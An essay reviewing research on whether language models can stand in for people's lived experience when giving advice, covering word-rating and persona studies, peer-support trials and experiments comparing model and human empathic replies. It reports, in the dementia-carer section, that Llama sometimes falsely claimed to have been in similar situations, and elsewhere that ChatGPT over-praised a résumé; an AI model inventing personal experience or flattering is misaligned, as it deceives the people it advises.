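The free-listing results are the most relevant to advice. No model scored above 0.38, and larger models did no better than small ones. About a third of what people listed concerned feelings and internal states, while the models listed fewer of these and more word associations. On 93 words used in both experiments, the models reached 78% of the best possible agreement when rating but only 32% when listing. They could identify the emotional side of a word when asked, but included it less often in their own lists.

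Listing four words is a different task from giving advice, and chatbots usually offer plenty of sympathy. Still, a model asked about going back to swimming might cover filters and wet adhesive but not mention that, for some people, the worst part is walking from the changing room to the water. The swimmer may do better by asking directly what people found hard.

### Teaching a model to match

A model can also learn to match people's ratings without gaining any experience. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on people's ratings of words. The correlation between its touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83, and after the training the correlation was above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 scales for senses and movement.

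The model had learned more than a list of answers, since training on Dutch ratings improved its ratings of English words, and training only on the senses also improved its ratings of movement. But when Wu and colleagues taught it about the senses through questions and answers, little of what it learned carried over to its word ratings. Its score for touch reached only 0.53, and five scales, including the one for sensations inside the body, did not improve at all. If learning transfers this poorly between two ways of asking about the same words, a good score on ratings is weak evidence that a model can advise someone about sore skin.

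### Insiders, and outsiders imagining them

Word ratings combine everyone's experience, but people who want advice from experience usually want it from a particular group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models reproduce what members of a group say about themselves. The study covered 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, all from 2023.

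For each identity, Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from members of the group, 100 from outsiders asked to answer as members, and 100 from each model told to speak from a member's perspective. One question was what it is like to be a person with that identity in American society today. Software turned each answer into a set of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers. For each of the model's answers, the researchers found the closest answer from a member and the closest from an outsider. If the outsiders' answers were reliably closer, the model sounded more like an outsider imagining the group than like a member.

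The researchers repeated the comparison with five other measures, which made 24 tests per identity across the four models. When asked what life is like, the models sounded significantly more like outsiders in 18 of the 24 tests for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On questions about politics, they did so in 27 of 48 tests for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people, but only 15 of 48 for White people. The models showed little sign of the problem when judging whether a message was offensive.

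Wang and colleagues quote a model's answer about immigration that was written as if by a person with impaired vision. It began by admitting that the speaker might not be able to "visually observe the nuances" of the border with Mexico, though few sighted people have observed them either. The answer resembles the sighted pretenders' descriptions of crossing a street because it treats blindness as the absence of sight and includes little that a blind person would know. However, Wang and colleagues' category also included people with low vision and colour-blind people, so some of the gap for this group may have arisen because the models treated "impaired vision" as blindness.

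Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how rarely people state their identity when they write. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is therefore often written by someone who isn't blind. White people seldom mention being White, which would explain why the models did so badly for them on the question about daily life. When the researchers replaced the labels "Black man" and "Black woman" with names typical of each group, the models' answers usually moved closer to what Black people had said.

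The same explanation might apply to patients. Someone on a stoma forum writes "my bag came off at work", while a leaflet refers to "a person with an ostomy". Asking a model to answer "as a person with an ostomy" could therefore produce an answer closer to the leaflet, although the study did not test this. Most people who want advice don't ask a model to play a patient, and the study provides less evidence about the ordinary answers they get.

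*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) reports a similar result for disability. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and two other models filled in questionnaires as disabled people, and gave these people less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of that may match real averages, since disability often reduces people's income. But a gloomy guess about satisfaction could harm someone deciding whether to have a stoma.

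Models can also be too positive. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT compared two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often praised that résumé excessively while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

### Why the answers are so alike

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group, on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of them in 100 attempts. The models often said that non-binary people struggle to get others to respect their pronouns. Some non-binary participants gave more complicated answers, and one used both "he" and "they".

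According to Wang and colleagues, this flattening happens because training rewards a model for predicting the likeliest text. That is only partly right. Suppose 90% of swimmers with a stoma write that their bag held and 10% write that it came off. With the penalty of −ln *p* that developers use in training, a model that gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.33.

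A model that ignores the minority almost completely, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, has an average penalty of

0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 ≈ 0.47.

The second model does worse, so this kind of training favours keeping the minority at its true share. But the model can learn that share only if it has enough text. If only three people have written about a problem, the model will mostly fill in the details from more common problems that look similar.

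Variety is also lost because a swimmer normally asks once and reads one answer, which will usually be the common one even if the model has the proportions right. Later training on ratings of answers can shift the proportions, because raters tend to prefer an answer that sounds balanced and agreeable to one that describes an unusual and unpleasant experience. Wang and colleagues think this training is the likely reason the two GPT models gave especially uniform answers. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this in two models that had not yet been trained this way. These models listed more feelings and internal states than the finished versions did, though still fewer than people. But they needed examples to do the task at all, and the examples may have influenced what they listed.

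Adding randomness does not solve the problem. Raising a setting called temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, but when Wang and colleagues raised it for GPT-4, the answers turned into nonsense before their meanings became as varied as people's.

Asking several models may not help much either. In Chlapanis and colleagues' experiments with abstract nouns, models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Even combining the lists from all 21 models brought the correlation with people's lists to only 0.39. Agreement among three chatbots is therefore weaker evidence that advice is sound than agreement among three patients.

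### Who is missing from the text

A model can't reproduce experience that nobody has written about. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and add that some cultures pass on knowledge mainly by speech. That share has probably fallen since, but people who have only recently gone online have had less time to leave a record.

When people can't easily write for themselves, relatives and professionals often write about them. Wang and colleagues mention that autistic people have tended to want less stigma and better accommodation of their needs, while carers and relatives may argue for medical treatment. As a result, they say, others have neglected what autistic people want. A model trained mostly on parents' accounts could give another parent good advice on getting through a school meeting and still misjudge what the child wants from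 it.

Designers already use models to write personas of people who are hard to recruit for research. Personas are fictional users that designers keep in mind when they plan a product. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites earlier work in which personas written by models seemed informative and consistent, but often relied on stereotypes and had less emotional nuance than those written by people. A reader who has never met anyone with Down syndrome would have trouble noticing these flaws.

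### Matching the average and advising one person

Nearly all the correlations above compare a model with an average. Suppose ten people rate how much it hurts to change their bag on a scale from 1 to 10, and nine say 1 while one says 9. A model that answers 1.8 matches the average exactly and would be a good guide for nine of them. The tenth might conclude that their pain is nothing to worry about, when it could be a sign of an infection or a badly fitting plate.

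Correlations can also hide errors that shift every rating by the same amount. If a model rated every procedure as two points less painful than patients did, it would still rank the procedures correctly, and its correlation with patients' ratings would be 1.

In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4's judgments of how good or bad things are matched individual people's judgments more closely than those people's judgments matched each other. Any good average of people's judgments would do the same, because individual quirks cancel out, so the result doesn't show remarkable insight into people. Someone whose experience is close to the average will benefit from this, but someone with an unusual experience needs an adviser who notices what is unusual about it.

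For common experiences, a model's closeness to the average is mostly an advantage. Thousands of people have written about their first weeks with a stoma, and a model's summary of their accounts is less likely to be skewed by one person's luck than advice from a friend who knows only their own case. Users who suspect that their case is different can say so and ask what people reported when things did not go as expected. Chlapanis and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that direct questions will bring out information that the model has but would otherwise leave out.

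Written accounts are often missing for combinations of experiences. Many blind people have written about daily life, and so have many people with stomas, but few have written about being blind with a stoma. A person who is both needs to know how to check by touch that the stoma plate is flat and the skin beneath it is healthy. A model may have to combine sighted patients' advice, which relies heavily on looking at the skin, with sighted people's ideas about blindness. The answer could read as smoothly as one on a well-documented topic, such as returning to work, and the person asking would have no easy way to tell that nobody had ever tried it.

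## Trials of human peer support: what having been there adds

Someone who is blind and has managed a stoma for years could tell a newcomer in the same position how to check the plate by touch, and would also be proof that it can be done. A language model can pass on the method if somebody has written it down, but it can't show from its own experience that it works. How much its users lose depends on how much an experienced person's presence helps. The best evidence comes from trials of peer workers, who support others through something they have been through themselves. Most of these trials took place in mental health services.

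### What peer workers do

Six job centres in southern Germany offered unemployed people in psychological distress a choice of short-term psychotherapy, job coaching and a "peer navigator". Adam, Tomašković and colleagues (2026), in *3for1 intervention program*, describe the navigators as people who had lived through mental illness and life crises, many of whom had also been out of work. The navigators had a day and a half of training and worked about seven hours a week. They told clients about their own difficulties, helped them with forms and went with them to appointments.

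One client, a woman in her late forties who was short of money and getting divorced, had 22 contacts with her navigator. The navigator went to appointments with her and helped gather the documents the job centre required. She found work, but she also had 11 sessions of psychotherapy and 18 of job coaching, so nobody can tell how much the navigator contributed.

*How Does the Mental Health Lived Experience Workforce Describe and Enact Our Discipline?* (Roper, Sharpe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 sources on what peer workers know and do. Peer workers say they draw on having been there, which often means having lost control over their own treatment as well as having had a diagnosis. This experience includes tacit knowledge of how the mental health system works. They also say they know what makes a relationship helpful, partly because many once received unhelpful support and set out to do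 it differently. And they say they know how to use their own story deliberately, sharing only the parts relevant to the other person.

Peer workers also define the job by what they won't do. They don't assess people, and they stay out of clinical meetings unless the person they support wants them there. Some choose not to read that person's clinical notes. This is how the profession describes itself. Roper and colleagues required every source to have at least one author with lived experience, excluded clinician-dominated research, and did not grade the quality of the rest. Their review is good evidence of what peer workers are trying to do, but it can't establish that their approach works.

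Peer support can be hard on the people who provide it. *A systematic review of the barriers and facilitators to lived experience involvement* (Shaw, Shirley and colleagues, 2026) covered 33 qualitative studies and found that co-workers often did not understand the peers' role. Some peers felt more stigmatised inside the service than they had before.

### Peers and professionals in the same job

Finding out what experience adds requires comparing people who have it with people who do the same work without it. *Involving adults who use mental health services as providers*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, comes closest. It covered trials up to March 2012 and found five that made this comparison, with 581 clients in all. In four of them, peers or professionals worked as case managers, who coordinate a client's care. In the fifth, they led group therapy.

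Cochrane reports most results as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The differences in symptoms (−0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.05) and client satisfaction (−0.22, −0.69 to 0.25) were not statistically significant, since both intervals include zero. Quality of life, hospital admissions and length of stay did not differ significantly either. Clients who had a peer used crisis and emergency services slightly less (−0.34, −0.60 to −0.07), but Cochrane considers this evidence low-quality, and one positive result among so many outcomes could easily be due to chance. Across the review, outcome assessors often knew which kind of worker a client had, and there was a high risk that researchers had reported outcomes selectively.

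Having been there may still add something, because the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate difference in satisfaction. The professionals also presumably had training that most of the peers lacked, so the two groups could have similar results because experience and training both help. They could also have similar results because neither matters much and clients benefit from regular attention from anybody decent. The peers also worked differently, spending more time face to face with clients and less in the office or on the telephone.

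Cochrane also found no evidence that employing peers causes harm, but none of the trials reported whether clients were harmed, so this finding is not very reassuring.

A cleaner trial would vary only whether peer workers disclose their own history. The same workers would follow the same manual with all their clients but mention that history to a randomly chosen half. Many workers would probably refuse, because they see being open about their history as central to the job.

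### Adding a peer to usual care

More trials compare usual care with usual care plus a peer. These can help a health service decide whether to hire peers, but they can't separate the effect of the peer's experience from the effect of extra time and company. Cochrane found six such trials, with 2,215 people, and reported no significant differences in quality of life, empowerment, satisfaction or hospital use. None of the six reported on symptoms. The estimated effect on satisfaction was large, at 0.76, but its confidence interval ran from −0.59 to 2.10, so the estimate is close to useless.

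Later evidence is somewhat more favourable. Cooper, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health*, reviewed 35 earlier reviews of paid peer support, covering 426 studies. The results were mixed, but some pooled analyses found improvements in depression (particularly around childbirth), in people's confidence that they could manage, and in "recovery", which in this field means living well whether or not the symptoms have gone.

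Cooper and colleagues rated all but one of the 35 reviews as low or critically low in quality. These ratings assess the reviewers' methods, so the underlying trials may be better than the ratings suggest. Fang and colleagues' 2022 review of support for depression during pregnancy and after birth got the lowest rating, but they pooled 16 randomised trials with 3,154 women and judged the trials' overall risk of bias to be low. The finding about childbirth may therefore be sounder than it looks. But many reviews included the same studies, one of which appeared in nine reviews, so agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than it seems.

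The UPSIDES trial, reported in *Effectiveness of peer support for people with severe mental health conditions* (Puschner, Nakku and colleagues, 2025), is a useful check because it was large and ran in very different places. Researchers recruited 615 people, who had been ill for about 15 years on average, in Germany, Uganda, Tanzania, Israel and India. They randomly chose 305 to be offered a trained peer worker straight away and put the rest on a waiting list. Everyone kept their usual care. The peer group had about seven sessions each, mostly one-to-one, though the Israeli site used small groups.

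Puschner and colleagues estimated how much more the peer group's scores changed each month than the waiting group's. The table shows those estimates multiplied by eight, to cover the eight-month main follow-up period, and divided by the spread of scores at the start. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if peer support had no effect.

| Outcome | Range of scale | Extra change over eight months | In standard deviations | p |
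|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social inclusion (main outcome) | 16 to 64 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.052 |
| Empowerment | 28 to 112 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
| Hope | 8 to 64 | 2.6 | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| Stage of recovery | 1 to 5 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.157 |
| Health and social problems (lower is better) | 0 to 48 | −0.6 | −0.08 | 0.266 |

The effect on social inclusion, the main outcome, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Puschner and colleagues still conclude that peer support improved social inclusion, because two of the measure's three parts improved and the effect on the total score became significant once they excluded people in the peer group who had attended fewer than three sessions. But excluding them partly undoes the randomisation, since people who keep attending may have been more likely to improve anyway. The results for hope and empowerment don't depend on this exclusion.

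Those gains are small, and they come from questionnaires filled in by people who knew whether they had a peer worker or were on a waiting list. The only scale that researchers filled in, which covered health and social problems, showed no clear difference between the groups. Waiting may also have made people feel worse. In the first four months, average hope rose from 43.3 to 45.1 in the peer group and fell from 43.2 to 42.2 in the waiting group, so the fall accounted for more than a third of the gap at four months. Puschner and colleagues acknowledge that something other than peer support itself could have helped, because the trial didn't compare it with another activity.

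An English trial called ENRICH got a different result. *Peer support for discharge from inpatient mental health care* (Gillard, Bremner and colleagues, 2022) compared peer support for people leaving psychiatric hospital with care as usual and, according to Puschner and colleagues, found no effect on hope or social inclusion. Puschner and colleagues suggest that ENRICH may have measured these too early, at four months. That doesn't fit their own data well, because the UPSIDES groups differed as much on hope at four months as at eight. They also suggest that the results may differ because ENRICH's peer workers concentrated on connecting people to existing support, and put less emphasis on building a relationship and sharing their own experience. If that explains the difference, sharing experience may be part of what helps. But the trials also differed in their patients, countries and questionnaires,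 and two trials are too few to settle the question.

According to The Mental Elf, a website about mental health research, most of the evidence concerns one-to-one support, and trials of groups have not yet provided enough. This gap matters because many people giving up drink or living with a stoma would look for peers in a group.

Trials in other fields also find that people can value a peer without their health measurably improving. *Implementing strategies in consumer and community engagement in health care* (2014) describes work on diabetes education by Forbes and colleagues, whose participants said that peer support helped them, but whose literature review found no clinical benefit from peer educators. Forbes and colleagues proposed testing separately whether peers improve the experience of care and whether they improve health. The article also cites a review by Maticka-Tyndale and Barnett,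 which found that peer leaders could change young people's knowledge and norms about HIV risk. A "peer" in such programmes is usually another young person, who need not have HIV, so being similar to the listener may have some effect even if the peer hasn't lived with the condition.

### Recovery stories without the storyteller

A peer worker offers both an account of what happened to them and someone to talk to. The two NEON trials tested the accounts alone, so they are the closest this literature comes to testing what a language model could pass on.

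The researchers built a website of stories told in video, audio, text or pictures by people who had recovered from mental health problems. The collection grew from 348 to 659 stories during the trials. Users could ask the site to match them with a story, pick one at random or browse. After each story, they said how hopeful it had left them. They had no contact with the storytellers. Both trials took place in England and randomly assigned people to get access either immediately or after a year. During that year, the control group, who were waiting for access, saw a version of the site without the stories. Everyone kept their usual care.

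*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial for people who had not had psychosis in the previous five years. Most of its 1,023 participants had depression, anxiety or a related problem. After a year, quality of life was 0.13 points higher with the stories than without them, on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.26). People's sense that their life had meaning was 0.22 points higher, also on a seven-point scale. When planning the trial, the researchers had taken about 0.25 points as the smallest difference in quality of life that would matter. They still recommend the site, mainly because it is cheap for what it achieves.

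In a companion paper, Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2024) report the trial's results for 739 people who had experienced psychosis. The difference in quality of life was 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21), and no other measure improved. Slade and colleagues conclude that the site is worth offering to people without psychosis but not, for now, to everyone with it.

The trials give little reason to think the stories work for one group and not the other, because the gap between 0.13 and 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of about 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.20. Access to the stories probably helped slightly on average, but less than the researchers had hoped.

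The trials may underestimate the effect of recovery stories. In the psychosis trial, 43% of the control group found such stories elsewhere during the year, and 66 of the 370 people with access never opened one. Some had apparently signed up to get the shopping vouchers. Over the year, people who used the site typically requested only four stories in that trial and three in the other.

Having a person there seems to matter most for hope. In the psychosis trial, people with access to the stories ended the year slightly less hopeful than the control group, by 0.07 standard deviations (from 0.21 less to 0.08 more). In UPSIDES, peer workers raised hope by 0.19 standard deviations. The two trials used different scales, patients and lengths of follow-up, and seven meetings are a bigger dose than four recordings. Even so, the comparison suggests that hearing recovery stories does less for hope than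 meeting regularly with someone who has recovered. It can't show whether the peer's history or just the company made the difference.

An average can also hide the effect of the stories that worked. Users in the psychosis trial said about half the stories they rated had made them more hopeful and 9% had made them less hopeful. People who found at least one story that left them "much more hopeful" finished the year with quality of life 0.34 points above the control group. Slade and colleagues treat a causal link only as a hypothesis, since people who can find such a hopeful story may already be getting better. If the link holds up, finding the right story matters more than having hundreds of them. A language model might be good at finding it, because it can prompt users to describe what they are facing before it suggests a story, but NEON used a simpler system based on ratings and profiles.

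The NEON researchers presented every story exactly as its teller had made it, so users also encountered each storyteller as a particular person. The researchers theorize that feeling connected to the teller or the story is part of what helps. A typical chatbot answer blends hundreds of accounts into general advice, with no individual teller to feel connected to, so even NEON's modest benefit may not carry over to such answers.

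### What a model can do without being an example

Drawing mostly on interviews, researchers have proposed several ways shared experience might help. Roper and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Watson that lists five: the peer's lived experience, the emotional work of building a relationship ("love labour"), the peer's position between patients and staff, practical and social support that builds on people's strengths, and the benefits of being a helper. None of the trials separates their effects, but they have different implications for a language model.

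A peer can be a role model, but a language model can only point to one. The NEON results suggest that directing a frightened new patient to one whole account by a real person would help more than telling them that many people cope well. But role models are a poor guide to a patient's chances of doing as well. UPSIDES accepted only peer workers who were in recovery and had stayed out of hospital for at least three months before training, so nobody in the trial met a peer worker who was still struggling as badly as they were. A language model could give the patient the encouraging account along with how many people in a good survey had done as well.

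Shared identity is harder for a model to replace. Peers disclose their own history partly to reduce shame, and Roper and colleagues describe being willing to be vulnerable as part of connecting. When a peer worker says "I was sectioned too", meaning detained in hospital under mental health law, they risk being judged for it, and the other person can see that. The same words from a model would be false, and the model would risk nothing. Some people may find it easier to tell a model something shameful because no one is there to judge them, but that is different from being accepted by someone with the same history. In UPSIDES, the two parts of social inclusion that improved were about feeling less alone and more accepted. The most a model can do here is help people find a group and encourage them to go.

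Practical knowledge is much easier for a model to pass on. A model could have explained the German client's benefit forms, and probably more of the rules than her navigator knew, though it could not have sat beside her at the job centre. Peers also pick up local knowledge that they seldom write down, such as which official to ask for. The trials provide very little evidence about the value of practical tips, because they measured outcomes such as hope, quality of life and hospital use, not whether anyone's advice was right. A hairdryer trick could save a swimmer's afternoon without changing any of those scores. Weak results for peer support therefore don't show that practical advice from experience is worthless, whether it comes from a peer or a model.

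Peer support is also meant to be mutual, with both people giving and receiving help and sharing responsibility for how it goes. Users owe a model nothing in return, so they can easily ask it the same question for the fifth time at three in the morning, but they never get to be the helper. If helping others is good for people, as Watson's review suggests, someone who has been sober for a year may gain from answering a newcomer's call, and will get fewer calls if newcomers ask a model instead. Fewer calls could be a relief for overstretched volunteers. A charity could use a model to answer questions about filters and forms, and keep its volunteers for callers who want to talk to someone who has had the same experience.

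## Experiments comparing model answers with answers from people

A charity that divides its work between a model and volunteers needs to know how their answers differ. Researchers have compared model and human answers most directly in dementia care, where relatives ask each other for advice on forums and many who answer have cared for someone themselves.

### Eighty-five questions from dementia carers

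*One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 questions that carers posted in 2023 on ALZConnected, the Alzheimer's Association's forum. Other carers had already replied to each question, and the researchers added one answer each from a physician, GPT-4 and CareGPT. They built CareGPT so that GPT-4 would first look up the four most similar discussions among more than 50,000 forum posts.

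Another model, LLaMA 3.3, scored the answers from 0 to 1. On empathy and encouragement, GPT-4 averaged 0.88 and the carers 0.60. On concrete information and advice, GPT-4 and CareGPT both averaged above 0.92 and the carers 0.69. No carers judged the answers, but LLaMA's scores agreed closely with those of three graduate-level raters who marked the answers to 15 of the questions.

Two features of the design probably favoured the models. GPT-4's answers were on average about 157 words longer than carers' comments, which gave them more room for sympathy and suggestions. The researchers also scored each carer's comment separately and took the average. For example, three carers might reply to a question about a husband who wanders at night. One explains where to fit a lock and scores 0.8 for information, another asks who has legal authority over his money and scores 0.5, and a third just says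 how sorry they are and scores 0.2. The carers' score is 0.5, although the person who asked can read all three replies.

The relevance measure had a similar problem. It compared the meaning of each answer with the meaning of the question, so a carer who described what happened with their own mother could get a lower score for moving off the topic. GPT-4 scored 0.73 on this measure and the carers scored 0.64.

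CareGPT's answers barely differed from GPT-4's, even though raters who checked a sample found that 82% of the posts it looked up had visibly influenced its answers. Forum posts alone were evidently not enough to make the model answer like a carer. But Ni and colleagues had told both systems and the physicians to imagine sitting in their office with the carer. That instruction practically asks for a medical consultation, and the carers on the forum never received it.

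### What the models left out

One carer in Ni and colleagues' collection recommended door locks placed high up, because nothing else had let them sleep. Other carers asked whether the family had financial power of attorney, or described something that had happened the week before. The models rarely tied their advice to a particular time like this. They mostly gave lists of steps and referred people to doctors, respite care and the Alzheimer's Association. The carers' replies also covered more subjects, including money and everyday events.

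Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, told models to answer like peers and compared the results with carers' replies from ALZConnected and a Reddit forum about Alzheimer's disease. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the text in the carers' replies, compared with 1.7% for Llama 3.1, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini. All three models are small, so newer and larger ones might do better.

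The researchers also read 1,000 of the carers' replies and sorted the personal stories in them by purpose. The most common kind, at 25.7%, helped people navigate the care system. In one, a carer who had moved their father into a home for people with memory loss had learned to ask about staffing and how the home handled changes in behaviour. Another 19.3% were about grief, and 18.2% gave practical advice based on what the writer had tried. Only 4.7% were warnings, but losing these may do the most harm. One warning described a family who thought turning off the stove would be enough, until the mother found another way to use it.

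The models usually recognised the same dangers without describing how a precaution could fail. Where a carer might have described a time when one did, GPT-4o-mini wrote, "Your instincts to protect her from potential scams and misunderstandings are caring." This reply is kind but doesn't help prevent a scam. Llama sometimes falsely claimed to have been in similar situations.

A model could honestly give much of this content without having cared for a parent. For example, it could warn that some people with dementia find a way around a stove that has been turned off. But it lacks the standing of a carer who felt guilty about choosing a care home and tells another carer that needing help was not a failure.

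Neither study counted how often a reply disagreed with the person asking, which would be worth measuring because a carer who insists their father is still safe to drive may need somebody to disagree. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) also found that models' replies to posts in mental health forums were more generic than people's and less tied to the writer's circumstances.

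### The human replies make a difference

How well a model does in these comparisons depends a good deal on whose answers it is compared with. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) ran four experiments in which people repeatedly chose between a reply from a person and one from GPT-4o. Participants always received the reply they chose and knew which source it came from. Some of the imagined situations involved grief, such as going to your father's house to tell him at last how much you care and finding that he has died in his sleep.

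The last column of the table shows how much higher people rated the model's replies on a seven-point scale. The first figure is for overall quality and the others are for empathy.

| Who wrote the human replies | Situations | Chose the human reply | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research assistants | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Undergraduate research assistants | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
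| Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | Imagined | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Online participants | People's own lives | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In the third experiment, the human replies came from people who were good at writing them, and the advantage shrank to about a fifth of its size but did not disappear. That experiment also used different situations, which may explain part of the drop. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht had earlier reported, in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, that observers rated a model's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

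The results of medical comparisons also depend on whom the model is compared with. Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment by John Ayers and others in which health professionals who did not know who had written each answer preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians on a Reddit forum 78.6% of the time. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which people preferred a model's medical answers to a generalist physician's, but not to specialists'.

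For lived experience, the equivalent of the specialist is a trained peer worker with time to answer properly. The carers on ALZConnected were volunteers, and some may have typed their replies while watching a parent. A model that outscores them would not necessarily outscore a good helpline volunteer. But many people can't reach a good helpline volunteer at two in the morning, so the forum is the more realistic comparison for them.

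### The effect of saying that a model wrote it

In a 2024 paper, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested how a reply's source and its label each affect whether people feel heard. As Wenger and colleagues describe it, participants wrote about a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply from a person or a model, and were told that a person or a model had written it. The model's replies made participants feel more heard, but participants felt less heard when they believed a model had replied. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants felt equally heard by either source.

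Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they believe a person wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 people, a model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and several models. People gave lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot could answer at once.

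Telling people who wrote a reply doesn't always change which one they prefer. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, patients preferred AI-drafted messages to human-drafted ones, whatever they were told about who wrote them. About 85% were satisfied with the AI drafts, compared with 76% for the human ones. The AI drafts also scored 0.43 points higher on a five-point scale of how cared for patients felt.

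### Prejudice, or a fair judgement

On one reading, the label effect is prejudice, and people who find the same words less comforting after learning that a model wrote them are turning down help for no good reason. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues did not call it prejudice in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), but they focused on how a model's apparently empathic words make people feel, and argued that such words could improve human welfare. On that view, feeling worse only because of a label is a loss.

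The alternative is that people are judging correctly, because a person's reply conveys more than its words. The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the nine studies, argues that empathy helps people predict how someone will treat them later. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that real empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, but does so less when it takes little effort or is automatic. If a neighbour spends an evening writing to a new widow, the widow has some reason to expect that the neighbour might also visit. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) summarises experiments in which people who thought that a human had put in more effort reported more empathy, trust and support.

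Some of the evidence favours this second reading. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as we would expect if people are reacting to what a model lacks. A general dislike of machines would presumably also make a model's arguments less convincing, but *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages with an AI label were just as persuasive.

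Other results fit this explanation less well. In all four of Wenger and colleagues' experiments, participants thought the model had put more effort into its replies than the people had, so they did not treat its replies as effortless, though they may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed. The human writers in these experiments were also strangers who would never write again, so there was no future commitment to predict. People may be applying a habit that works well with neighbours to a situation where it is of little use.

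The evidence has a bigger gap on lived experience, because these experiments compare only "a person" with "an AI". A person who has never been bereaved can't speak from experience when telling a widow that it gets easier. Adding a third label, such as "someone who lost their husband four years ago", would show how much of the preference is for a human and how much is for someone who has had the same experience. The researchers would need real replies from such people, since with false labels they would only measure how well an invented history works.

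Both readings are probably right about different parts of a reply. A correct tip about where to put a door lock is no less valuable because a model passed it on. But it is reasonable to take less comfort from "I'm here for you" when no person is there. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the people who felt better when a reply was labeled as human were responding to care they wrongly believed a person had shown them.

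### Live conversations and chosen partners

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that claims about models' superior empathy come from experiments with short emotional passages. Those results may not apply to a conversation, which is what someone who has just moved a parent into a care home usually needs.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a recent emotional experience with either an AI or another participant. The conversations lasted only five minutes. Participants first chose which kind of partner they wanted, but the researchers assigned partners at random regardless of the choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew which kind of partner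 they had.

About two-thirds of participants chose the AI. Among them, those who got the AI rated the conversation 0.72 points higher for empathy and 1.22 points higher for satisfaction than those who got a person. Among participants who chose a person, those who got the AI did not rate the conversation significantly higher for empathy, but they were somewhat more satisfied. Another model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic for both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

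This casts some doubt on Wenger and colleagues' ratings, because everyone who rated a model's reply in their experiments had just chosen to receive one. It is also a problem for any plan to send all of a helpline's callers to a chatbot first, since callers who wanted to talk to a person may benefit less from the chatbot.

The conversations also changed whom people wanted to talk to next. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had feared, but those who had asked for a person got less emotional support than they had expected. A trained peer worker might have met those expectations better than a random participant with five minutes' notice.

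### What happens over weeks

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study, carried out with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. During the study, people's preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations had become personal. No group spent the month talking to a person, so the study can't show whether people were better or worse off than they would have been with human company.

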